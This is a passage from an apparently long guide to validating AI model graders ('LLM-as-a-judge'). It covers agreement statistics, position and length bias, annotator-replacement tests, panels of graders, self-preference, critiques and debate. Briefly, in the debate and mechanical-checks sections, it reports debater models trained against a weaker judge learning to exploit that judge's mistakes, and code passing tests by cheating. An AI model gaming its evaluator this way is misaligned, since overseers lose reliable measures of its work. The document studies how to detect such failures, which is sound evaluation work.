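| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |

Every grader scores higher on raw agreement than on kappa, by an average of 38.6 points across the 21 graders on MT-Bench. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the cause, explains only part of this gap. Their agreement figure also leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. If people's non-tie choices split evenly between the two answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and Gemini's 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70 instead of 0.51. The rest of the gap probably comes from the ties. On JudgeBench, the chance correction accounts for nearly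 all of GPT-4o's gap, since 66.7% agreement with a 50% baseline gives a kappa of 0.33.

A grader can predict people's preferences about as well as the best models and still often fail to recognize the right answer. The four graders perform almost equally well on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench two are excellent and two are poor. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B is fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. The researchers switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, which might do better in normal use.

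#### Position bias

Norman and colleagues also repeated comparisons to measure test-retest reliability and swapped the order of the answers to measure position bias, which is the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in a given position. Qwen 3 8B had a high reliability of 0.992 but also the strongest position bias, at 0.192, so the answer in one position won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of only 0.004.

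A grader that always chose the answer shown first would give the same verdicts when rerun, so the developer has to show each pair in both orders to detect this fault. Suppose a grader chooses whichever answer is shown first on 20% of pairs and chooses the same answer in both orders on the rest. It then chooses the first answer in 60% of all comparisons, a bias of 0.10. If it instead chooses the first answer both times on 10% of pairs and the second both times on another 10%, the bias is zero, but the order still decides the verdict on 20% of pairs. The developer should therefore also count how often swapping the order changes the verdict.

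Swapping the order of the two answers changes a grader's verdict more often on hard questions. The median grader changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-4o mini did so on 13% and 38%. A simple remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of grader runs. It removes the advantage of position but doesn't make the grader better at recognizing right answers.

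### Agreement in medicine and law

In 2024, Szymanski and colleagues compared model graders with experts and also tried telling the grader to act as an expert. When choosing which of two answers was better overall, the graders agreed with dietitians 68% of the time and with mental health specialists 64% of the time. If each answer was equally likely to win, these figures correspond to kappas of only about 0.36 and 0.28.

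Having lay users judge the same pairs can help explain results like these. If the grader agrees with lay users more often than with the experts, it may be responding to qualities anyone can see, such as a clear layout. If it agrees equally rarely with both groups, the cause is more likely to be something else, such as ambiguous instructions. The graders from 2024 are now obsolete, but the comparison is just as useful with newer ones.

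*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda et al., 2026) compared five model graders with six clinicians on 524 answers to questions from health workers in Rwanda. The best grader, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only 4 of 11 criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored too leniently and GPT-5 too harshly. With these results, a developer could use Claude Opus 4.1 for the four criteria and keep clinicians for the other seven. A single average over all eleven would not show which criteria still need clinicians.

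Agreement can be higher when experts have broken the task into small questions. LexRubric, a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, has 12,337 pass-or-fail criteria. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEXRUBRIC*, asked three legal experts to apply the criteria to six models' answers to 50 questions. The model grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an expert on 79% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.59.

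The grader did better at ranking the models. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of models and found that the grader and an expert put them in the same order 90% of the time. A ranking averages over hundreds of verdicts, so many errors cancel out. The six models' overall scores also ranged widely, from 56% to 75%. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the grader would separate two close competitors, and it doesn't make the verdict on any single answer more reliable.

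Results for summaries of medical records are encouraging. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the best grader, o3-mini, reached an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818 with human evaluators. Its median score difference from them was zero, and it took 22 seconds per evaluation. It used a rubric that researchers had already validated for human use. A summary is also easier to check than medical advice because everything in it should appear in the record, whereas catching the error in the diltiazem answer requires knowledge of the guideline.

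### The alternative annotator test

A developer can't tell from kappa how much agreement is enough. The alternative annotator test checks whether the grader could replace a randomly chosen person from the group that labeled the answers. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed it for at least three people and 50 to 100 labeled items (*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

Suppose experts A, B and C each score the same 100 answers. For each answer, the test checks whether A's score or the grader's is closer to the scores from B and C. If the grader is closer on 15 answers, A is closer on 20, and they tie on 65, ties count for both. The grader therefore does at least as well as A on 80% of answers, and A does at least as well as the grader on 85%.

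A is slightly ahead, but the grader is far cheaper, so the test gives it an allowance, written ε. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the grader would replace experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The grader beats A if the data show, with little room for chance, that it trails A by less than the allowance:

share where the grader does at least as well > share where A does at least as well − ε

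In the example, the grader trails A by 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.06. With an allowance of 0.2, the grader is 2.5 standard errors inside the limit, which is convincing, but with an allowance of 0.1 it is less than one standard error inside and would not beat A. The test then repeats the comparison with B and C and corrects for multiple comparisons. The grader's winning rate is the share of experts it beats, and it passes if this rate is at least 50%. Because of the allowance, a grader can pass while being slightly worse than the people it replaces.

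Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and the results often depended on the criterion. On pictures of skin lesions, every model they tested passed on questions about color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Adding examples to the instructions sometimes helped a great deal. When GPT-4o mini rated summaries, four examples with the annotators' scores raised its average winning rate from 0 to 77%.

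Passing the test doesn't prove that a grader's verdicts are correct. Calderon and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail labels, the ideal grader under their test always predicts the majority verdict. If most of the annotators accept the diltiazem answer, a grader that rejects it does worse on that item. The test is therefore only as reliable as its annotators, and a grader that passes against non-experts may be making the same mistakes they do.

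#### When different people label different answers

Few projects can get the same experts to label every answer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a version that doesn't require this. It draws three human labels for each answer, replaces one at random with the grader's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. It repeats this on many resampled sets of answers. By default, alpha may fall by at most a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha). If the human labels have an alpha of 0.6, the limit is 0.04.

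The researchers ran 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with the standard instructions and 95 passed with the best instructions for each combination. About 100 items were often enough.

One image dataset also had established correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's results with accuracy. Nine combinations of model and instructions were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. However, people were right 94% of the time on these images, so agreeing with them nearly always meant being right.

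A pass means little when people hardly agree. If alpha is close to zero, the grader can't lower it much, and the allowance is at its largest. In simulations, a grader that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

### BenGER: a grader that passed on human work only

BenGER's developers used the alternative annotator test on answers to German law exams, which require students to name the relevant legal rule, define its elements, apply them to the facts and reach a conclusion. For each of 15 cases, Nagl and colleagues selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person allowed to use it, and one by a model.

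Each of the 45 solutions received three reviews from a pool of five people, who did not know its source. These reviewers were roughly at the level of law students around the first state examination, so the allowance for skilled annotators applied. The legal expert who wrote each case also graded its solutions. The main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, received the case, a reference solution and the solution under test. It scored each solution on ten criteria worth 100 points in total, with 50 needed to pass.

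| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the average reviewer | Human-written solutions | Model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Average difference in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Kappa for pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The human-written column includes solutions that people wrote with AI help. The average difference of 10.8 points is less than half the average gap between the highest and lowest of the three reviews, which was 23.9 points.

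In the alternative annotator test, GPT-5.4-mini beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions and none on model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues also ran a single-expert version, which compares how close the grader and each reviewer came to the case author's mark. The winning rates were the same, at 60% on human-written solutions and zero on model-written ones.

Inconsistency among reviewers can't explain the failure, because the average of three reviews was about as reliable for model-written solutions (ICC 0.87) as for solutions people wrote without AI (0.88), and more reliable than for solutions people wrote with AI (0.71).

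The small sample is a more serious problem. Each reviewer marked 14 to 21 of the human-written solutions but only 7 to 11 of the model-written ones. The test requires convincing evidence that the grader is good enough, so a grader can fail just because there is too little data. The results for all six graders that Nagl and colleagues tried help separate the two explanations. In each cell, the first figure is for human-written solutions and the second for model-written ones.

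| Grader | Reviewers beaten, out of 5 | Share of solutions on which it did at least as well as a reviewer | Average points above the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 / 0 | 62% / 41% | 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 / 1 | 54% / 64% | −2.1 / +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 / 0 | 57% / 45% | +0.6 / +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 / 0 | 58% / 27% | +6.8 / +18.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 / 0 | 56% / 45% | +2.1 / +5.8 |
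| Qwen3.5-397B | 0 / 0 | 41% / 28% | +8.7 / +16.7 |

All six graders failed the test on model-written solutions, but Opus 4.7 seems to have failed because there was too little data. It did at least as well as a reviewer on 64% of these solutions, a higher share than on human-written ones, but by the test's standard it still beat only one reviewer. The other five graders did worse on model-written solutions than on human-written ones, and Gemini did much worse. The decline is probably real for most of them, although the exact figures could easily change with more solutions.

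The passes are uncertain too. When Nagl and colleagues left out two solutions that Opus had not scored, GPT-5.4-mini's winning rate on human work rose from 60% to 80%. They describe the passes as a promising direction rather than an established result.

The last column shows a bias that would distort comparisons between people and models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored human-written solutions about 7 points higher than the reviewers did, and model-written solutions about 18 points higher. If the reviewers gave a student and a model the same score, Gemini would put the model about 11 points ahead. GPT-5.4-mini had almost no such bias on average, but it still failed on model-written solutions because its errors on individual solutions were too large. Adjusting a grader's average score would not correct those errors.

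### Why results on human work may not carry over

A well-organized legal analysis suggests that a student knows the law, but it is much weaker evidence of a model's knowledge. On LexRubric, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview earned 95% of the points for clarity and structure but only 70% of those for legal accuracy. A grader that partly rewards organization will therefore agree with experts more often on human work than on model outputs, because organization does little to distinguish answers when nearly all of them are well organized.

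BenGER's results for individual criteria fit this explanation. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's and the reviewers' scores for whether the result was correct fell from 0.76 on human-written solutions to 0.62 on model-written ones. Agreement also fell on doctrinal knowledge and on whether the solution had identified the legal issues. There were only 15 model-written solutions, so these drops are suggestive at best.

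Models and students may also make different mistakes. Nagl and colleagues describe a common type of model-written solution that follows the right method but argues from the wrong legal rules. On a larger set of published exams, they flagged this problem in 11% of solutions from open-weight models and 3% from the leading closed models. They found these cases through the grader's own scores, so the count leaves out any that the grader missed.

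A strong grader can also easily spot many students' mistakes, but it may share a false belief with the model it grades, such as the one about diltiazem.

In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues asked models whether answers to French medical questions meant the same as the reference answers, and found that these verdicts also depended on which source had generated the answer. Old student exams with official marks provide inexpensive labels, but they can't replace expert labels on the models' own answers.

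### Length and elaborate language

A model grader can respond to presentation even when people wrote the work. OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led report from May 2026, examined how well models mark essays, using 761 psychology essays by 125 students at three British universities. According to the University of Cambridge, the models gave an essay the same or similar marks each time they marked it, and their marks were much closer to each other's than to human markers'.

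24tv.ua's *ИИ не способен адекватно оценивать тексты, написанные человеком* describes a test in which models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of Claude, marked university essays. They put essays in the same degree class as the human markers 63% of the time at Cambridge but only 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. They also pulled marks toward the middle, typically giving a few points less to an essay that a person had marked at 75 and a few points more to one marked at 50. The models were least accurate near the boundaries between classes, where a few points decide the result, so a validation sample needs borderline cases.

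ThePrint's *Can AI grade better than professors?* reports that the models also gave higher marks to longer essays and to those with more complex vocabulary and sentences. According to 24tv.ua, the models responded to these features in a way that human markers did not, which is evidence of bias. The link between length and marks alone wouldn't prove bias, because longer essays may cover more.

Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for length. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 graders. Both results can be right because the tasks were so different. Norman and colleagues' graders chose between two chatbot answers, while OpRaise's scored a long essay. Without a second essay to compare, a grader may rely on length and vocabulary as signs of effort.

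The measures also differ. A correlation between length and verdict depends on both the grader's preference for length and the quality of the answers. If the longer answers in a benchmark tend to be worse, a grader that favors length but also rewards quality could show a correlation of zero. Norman and colleagues caution that they used one set of instructions and one measure, and that other rubrics or tasks could give a different result. Their finding is good reason to worry less about length in ordinary pairwise comparisons, but it doesn't rule out length bias in a grader that scores long reports one at a time.

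### Perturbation tests

A developer can measure the effect of length directly by changing only the length of an answer. This is a perturbation test, in which the developer makes a controlled change to an answer, grades both versions and checks whether the score responds as it should. It is the equivalent for model graders of the paired-wording test for human raters. The table gives examples for the question about the heart patient.

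| Change | What a good grader does |
|---|---|
| Put the correct two-line answer under headings, with bold text | Gives the same score |
| Add a paragraph of true but general facts about atrial fibrillation | Gives the same score |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | Gives the same score |
| Replace procainamide with diltiazem | Fails the answer |
| Remove the warning against diltiazem | Takes off the points for the warning |

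Both kinds of change are necessary. A grader that gives every answer 7 out of 10 passes the first three and fails only the last two. A grader that scans for drug names might catch the diltiazem but also mark down the reworded answer.

RAND's Judge Reliability Harness, an open-source library, automates this kind of testing. Given a benchmark and a grader, it generates altered versions of the answers. Some differ only in formatting, wording or length, and others change the content to reverse the correct verdict. The developer then sees how often the grader gives the right verdict on each type of change.

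When a model writes the altered versions, someone has to check a sample of them. A paraphrase may drop an important qualification, in which case the grader is right to change the score. Added text can also meet another criterion of the rubric. For example, if the extra paragraph about atrial fibrillation mentions that impulses can bypass the atrioventricular node, the answer deserves the two points for explanation.

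The developer should also grade the unchanged answer several times. Suppose a grader changes its verdict on 6% of answers when it grades the same text again, and on 8% when the answer has new headings. Most of the changes in that 8% would have happened without the headings. As in the paired-wording test, the developer should count changes in each direction separately.

Perturbation tests need few expert labels because only changes that should alter the verdict require an expert. For example, a developer can test whether headings affect the score without knowing whether the answer is right. The developer can therefore run hundreds of perturbations with a few dozen expert labels, and repeat them whenever the grader model or its instructions change.

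A grader can pass every test of formatting, wording and length and still treat diltiazem as the right drug. Replacing procainamide with diltiazem in an answer would reveal this error, but only if someone who knows about the syndrome thought to test that change.

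## Grading when no expert labels are available

Sometimes a developer has no expert labels to check a grader against, perhaps because the subject has few experts or each answer takes days to verify. The developer can then have several model graders vote, have a model help non-expert raters find errors, or have a program check the answer.

Some faults in a grader can be detected without expert labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) screened five model graders for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They looked for missing or constant scores, tested whether a grader favored models from its own family, and checked whether the choice between two coaches depended on the grader. They found that some of one coach's answers broke off early, and that one grader reported hallucinations no other grader found. They stress that graders can agree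 and still be wrong, and that only independent expert grading can show whether the scores match expert judgment.

### Panels of model graders

Suppose each grader on a panel gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers, and the majority decides. The table shows how often the panel is wrong. In the middle row, all graders fail on the same 10% of answers and make their other mistakes independently.

| Graders' errors | One grader | Three graders | Nine graders |
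|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Half shared | 20% | 13.1% | 10.1% |
| All shared | 20% | 20% | 20% |

As with human raters, voting reduces independent errors but not shared ones. When half the errors are shared, the panel's error rate can't fall below 10%, no matter how many graders the developer adds. The diltiazem answer could easily be in that 10%, because every grader may have learned from the many pages that recommend the drug for ordinary atrial fibrillation.

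Researchers measure the overlap as the correlation between two graders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both graders fail on exactly the same answers. If n graders have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula estimates how many independent graders they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the half-shared row, ρ is 0.44, so nine graders are worth about two.

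Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost the same figure for real graders. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 items, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people on that item. The average correlation between graders was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent graders. Their majority vote was right on 72% of items, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

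Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the graders' errors may be defensible judgments. But nine graders also provided only about as much information as two independent ones on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which the preferred answer is known.

The best single grader scored 71.8%, about the same as the panel, and it beat the panel on two other datasets. But a developer without labels can't tell which grader is best, so it is fairer to compare the panel with a grader picked at random. The nine graders averaged 67.5%, so the panel gained 4.5 points. That is useful, but far less than the 26 points it would have gained if the graders' errors had been independent.

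#### Mixing companies and model sizes

Choosing graders from different companies does not make their errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about one percentage point above their average accuracy.

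Five small open-weight models were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the frontier models (0.07). A panel of six frontier and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders. Its majority vote was 91.5% accurate on RewardBench, slightly below that of the three frontier models, but it was more accurate than theirs on a set of safety comparisons, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Weak graders add independent evidence, but in a simple majority vote they can outvote graders that are right.

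Shared errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. If ten graders each judge the same 100 pairs, the developer has 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs. In up to 28% of the comparisons that Hossain and colleagues ran, a test that treated every vote as separate evidence found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not. A developer can avoid this mistake without labels by combining the votes on each pair before testing. Measuring how correlated the graders' errors are requires labels, at least on a similar set of questions.

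### When graders agree on the wrong reading

A developer without labels may be tempted to revise the rubric until the graders agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this approach with five graders on news summaries, HealthBench's medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, using 129,770 grading requests. They identified the clauses on which the graders disagreed most and had another model rewrite them without using human labels.

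On the news summaries, the new wording raised agreement among the graders (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.577 to 0.646. But their agreement with experts did not detectably improve. The estimated change in rank correlation was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Rewriting randomly chosen clauses hardly changed agreement among the graders, so disagreement did identify the clauses that they read differently. However, the model that rewrote the clauses could not know which reading the experts intended. If a rubric asks for "a suitable dose", for example, graders may disagree about whether a range is enough. Rewording the clause to accept a range will make them agree, even if the cardiologist wanted a dose calculated from the patient's weight. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then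 using a few human labels or the original instructions to settle what the clauses mean.

Awkward wording can also lead different graders to make the same mistake. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer contains no follow-up questions. In a preliminary check, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed an answer that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku gave this passing verdict even though its explanation correctly described the answer as failing. Stating the criterion positively, or asking directly whether the answer contains a question, might prevent this.

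#### An ambiguous rule in the Thai bar exam

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 model graders marked the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. They all had the official grading rules and a reference answer. The examiners mostly agreed on two of the three questions.

On the third question, some answers reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not say how to mark this. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2. Of the 26 graders, 22 scored in or near the higher range and three fell between the two ranges. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to the stricter examiner, but no grader matched that examiner's scoring consistently.

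A developer who saw only the graders' scores would have little reason to suspect that a qualified examiner could fail these answers. A panel's scores can therefore hide an ambiguity that experts would notice, though three answers to a single question are too few to show that graders always side with the majority.

#### Verifiable and subjective criteria

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five model graders with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlations between the scores of two model graders, two human raters, or one of each.

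| Criterion | Two graders | Two people | Grader and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the task's verifiable requirements | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Contains hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the verifiable requirements, graders agreed with people 88% as much as two people agreed with each other. On the other two criteria, the figures were only 58% and 66%. The graders still agreed with each other about as much as people did on those two criteria, so agreement within the panel did not reveal their lower agreement with people.

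Mukherjee and colleagues classify hallucinations as a subjective criterion, though whether an answer contains a false claim is normally a factual question. The human raters agreed only weakly on hallucinations, so some of the gap may come from errors they missed.

Averaging more graders improved agreement with people, but only to a limited extent. On hallucinations, a single grader's scores had a correlation of about 0.29 with the average of two people's scores. Averaging five graders raised this to about 0.41, compared with about 0.44 for a third person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of such graders would do worse than a person on both subjective criteria, though the predicted gap for hallucinations is only about 0.01.

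### Self-preference

A model that has learned something false can give a wrong answer because of it and then mark that answer correct. Another model trained on similar material may also mark it correct. Self-preference is therefore a form of error shared by the writer and the grader.

Self-preference bias in graders is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may be right. If a strong model writes the better answer in 80% of pairs, a perfect grader would choose that model's answer 80% of the time, so the model isn't necessarily biased if it chooses its own answers that often.

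Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to control for answer quality when measuring how much models favor their own answers. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and two other models scored the answers from 0 to 10. They treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equally good. For each model, they measured how often it chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it chose one particular outside answer over another in both orders. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for an outside answer, a bias of 31 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 23 points against its own answers.

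Eight models favored their own answers, nine disfavored them and three showed almost no bias. More capable models were not reliably less biased. A bias near zero does not always mean that a model judges well. Llama 3.2 3B nearly always changed its choice when the order of the answers changed, so it chose its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, and the outside answer also less than 1% of the time.

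The main weakness is that models decided which answers were equally good. Three human experts sorted a deliberately difficult set of answers by quality, and their groupings matched the models' classification of pairs about 80% of the time. If the two scoring models undervalue a model's answers, some pairs will look equal when that model's answer is better, and choosing it will count as bias.

#### Self-preference on medical questions

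In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven did. All eight showed this bias, including models whose answers the panel ranked among the worst.

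Part of the 1.22-position difference comes from the other graders, because a grader that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If all eight graders favored their own answers equally, each would move its own up by about 1.07 positions. Hiding the writers' names didn't prevent the bias, and revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 positions.

This method removes differences in answer quality but not differences in the models' knowledge. If one model wrongly treats diltiazem as safe for the heart patient, it will recommend the drug and then rank that answer above those that warn against the drug. If it is instead the only model to identify the danger, it will correctly rank its own answer higher than the other models do. The method counts both cases as self-preference, and the developer can't tell them apart without physicians' verdicts.

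Both Claude models in this study favored their own answers, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Yang and colleagues' study. These models were newer, and the questions required much more specialized knowledge, so a grader's own beliefs may have mattered more.

#### Bias or plain error?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used a control that needs questions with known answers. When a grader had answered a question wrongly, they paired its answer with a better one and recorded how likely the grader was to prefer its own. They then replaced the grader's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader was just as likely to prefer that answer, it was making an ordinary error.

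On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33.5% of being better and other models' wrong answers about 41%, so it graded poorly but did not favor itself. On general requests, where other models judged which answer was better, Gemma 2 9B did favor itself, giving its own worse answers a probability of 43.5% and other models' worse answers only about 21%. Across 16 older models and nine datasets, ordinary uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

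Wrong answers that a grader passes inflate the score, and the remedy depends on why it passed them. If the grader rates its own writing too highly, the developer can switch to a different grader. Switching won't help if the grader lacks knowledge of the subject and its replacement does too.

The simplest precaution when comparing two models' answers is to use graders from neither model's family. Excluding only the models that wrote the answers may not be enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of graders that handle images as well as text, found signs that models built on Qwen favor one another, so a panel of related models could share this bias.

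Yang and colleagues also asked strongly biased graders to pick the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but it makes accuracy only one vote in five. The polished diltiazem page could lose on accuracy and still win on depth, logic and clarity, so a developer who cares about correctness should let accuracy decide first.

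### Critiques that help a rater

A rater who would not notice an error may still be able to confirm it once a model points it out. A model could read the diltiazem page and write, "This patient has Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, and the guideline advises against diltiazem in that case." The rater then only has to find the passage in the guideline and check that it applies to the patient, which is much easier than working out what might be wrong.

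In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. To create errors with known locations, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. CriticGPT found substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

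The bug counts are stronger evidence than the preferences, because raters may also favor a critique for its presentation. The researchers reduced this problem by showing raters a description of the known bug. They also note that better human reviewers surely exist, so the result applies to typical paid contractors.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, and a reviewer who believed them could mark good code as wrong. When contractors edited the model's critiques, their reviews were more thorough than those by people working alone and contained fewer invented problems than the model's own. In translation rating, though, a minority of raters kept most of the false error marks they were shown. A critique helps only if raters check it, so each objection should cite a line of code, a calculation or a passage in a source.

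Critiques can also improve existing labels. A critic model found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks that did not involve code. A developer could run a critic on answers that raters passed and ask them to reconsider only those where the critic raises a specific objection.

### Debate between models

A single critic can be persuasive but wrong. In a debate, two models argue for different answers, so each has a reason to expose errors in the other's case. A person or a weaker model reads the arguments and decides between the answers.

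Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate with questions about science fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text, and the researchers told judges to trust only those. Human judges without help chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time. They did so 78% of the time with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. The researchers assigned the adviser to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

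With models as judges, the experiment also varied how persuasive the arguments were. More persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Ordinary rating is closer to the single-adviser setup, because the rater reads a persuasive answer and nobody argues against it.

Many real questions don't meet the conditions of this test. The researchers chose questions with one clear right answer, and all the evidence was in a single text that a program could search. If both debaters recommend the wrong drug, the judge can't choose the right one.

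#### Later results and failures

Later studies used claims about the real world. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after an AI debate than after advice from a single model, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics across five experiments. In the main debate experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

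Accuracy started low because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to hold a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of these beliefs and raised accuracy to 57.6%, but guessing would give 50%. The reported percentages imply about 92 participants in this experiment, so the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is far too low for a grader.

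Voting on the answers people gave after the debate was more accurate than individual judgment. Groups were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. More confident people were more often right. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they gave only about 28% of the judgments.

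Debate was less reliable with models as judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Gemma 3 4B's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus also lowered accuracy, because judges in the minority tended to give in even when they were right. Independent votes are therefore safer than a forced consensus.

Carro and colleagues also list earlier failures of debate. Short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about stories the judges had not read in full. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate often did no better than letting the judge answer directly. In a 2026 experiment, training debaters against a weaker model judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

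These results suggest that debate works best when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and the judge can check what they say. Debaters discussing the heart patient should therefore quote the guideline's advice on the syndrome, with a link the rater can open. Two confident explanations of how the heart conducts impulses would give a layperson much less to check.

### Mechanical checks

A program can sometimes check an answer without anyone judging how convincing it is. It can run code against tests, recalculate a total, confirm that a quotation appears in its source or verify a formal proof. Headings, a confident tone and the identity of the model that wrote the answer do not affect these checks.

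The check can miss errors that its specification doesn't cover. In an example from McAleese and colleagues, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir. The model's code checked whether the file's path started with that name, so it would also open files in /safedir-private. Suppose the tests use one file inside /safedir and another in an unrelated folder. The faulty code would pass both tests. CriticGPT flagged the problem, and a developer could turn its critique into a new test that the code fails.

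Developers can make it harder for incorrect code to pass tests by accident or by cheating. They can keep some tests hidden from the model, include unusual inputs and plant known bugs to see whether the tests catch them. Planting bugs gives a direct estimate of the false acceptance rate, though only for the kinds of bug that developers thought to plant.

Most criteria for written answers are hard to turn into code. Han and Kim had a model try to match 75 parts of their rubrics to simple programs that detected repetition, cut-off endings, formatting errors or copied words, but it found no suitable match. More specialized programs might cover some of them. For the heart patient, a program could confirm that a quoted warning appears in the guideline, but deciding whether the warning applies to this patient requires reading the case.

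#### What a formal proof establishes

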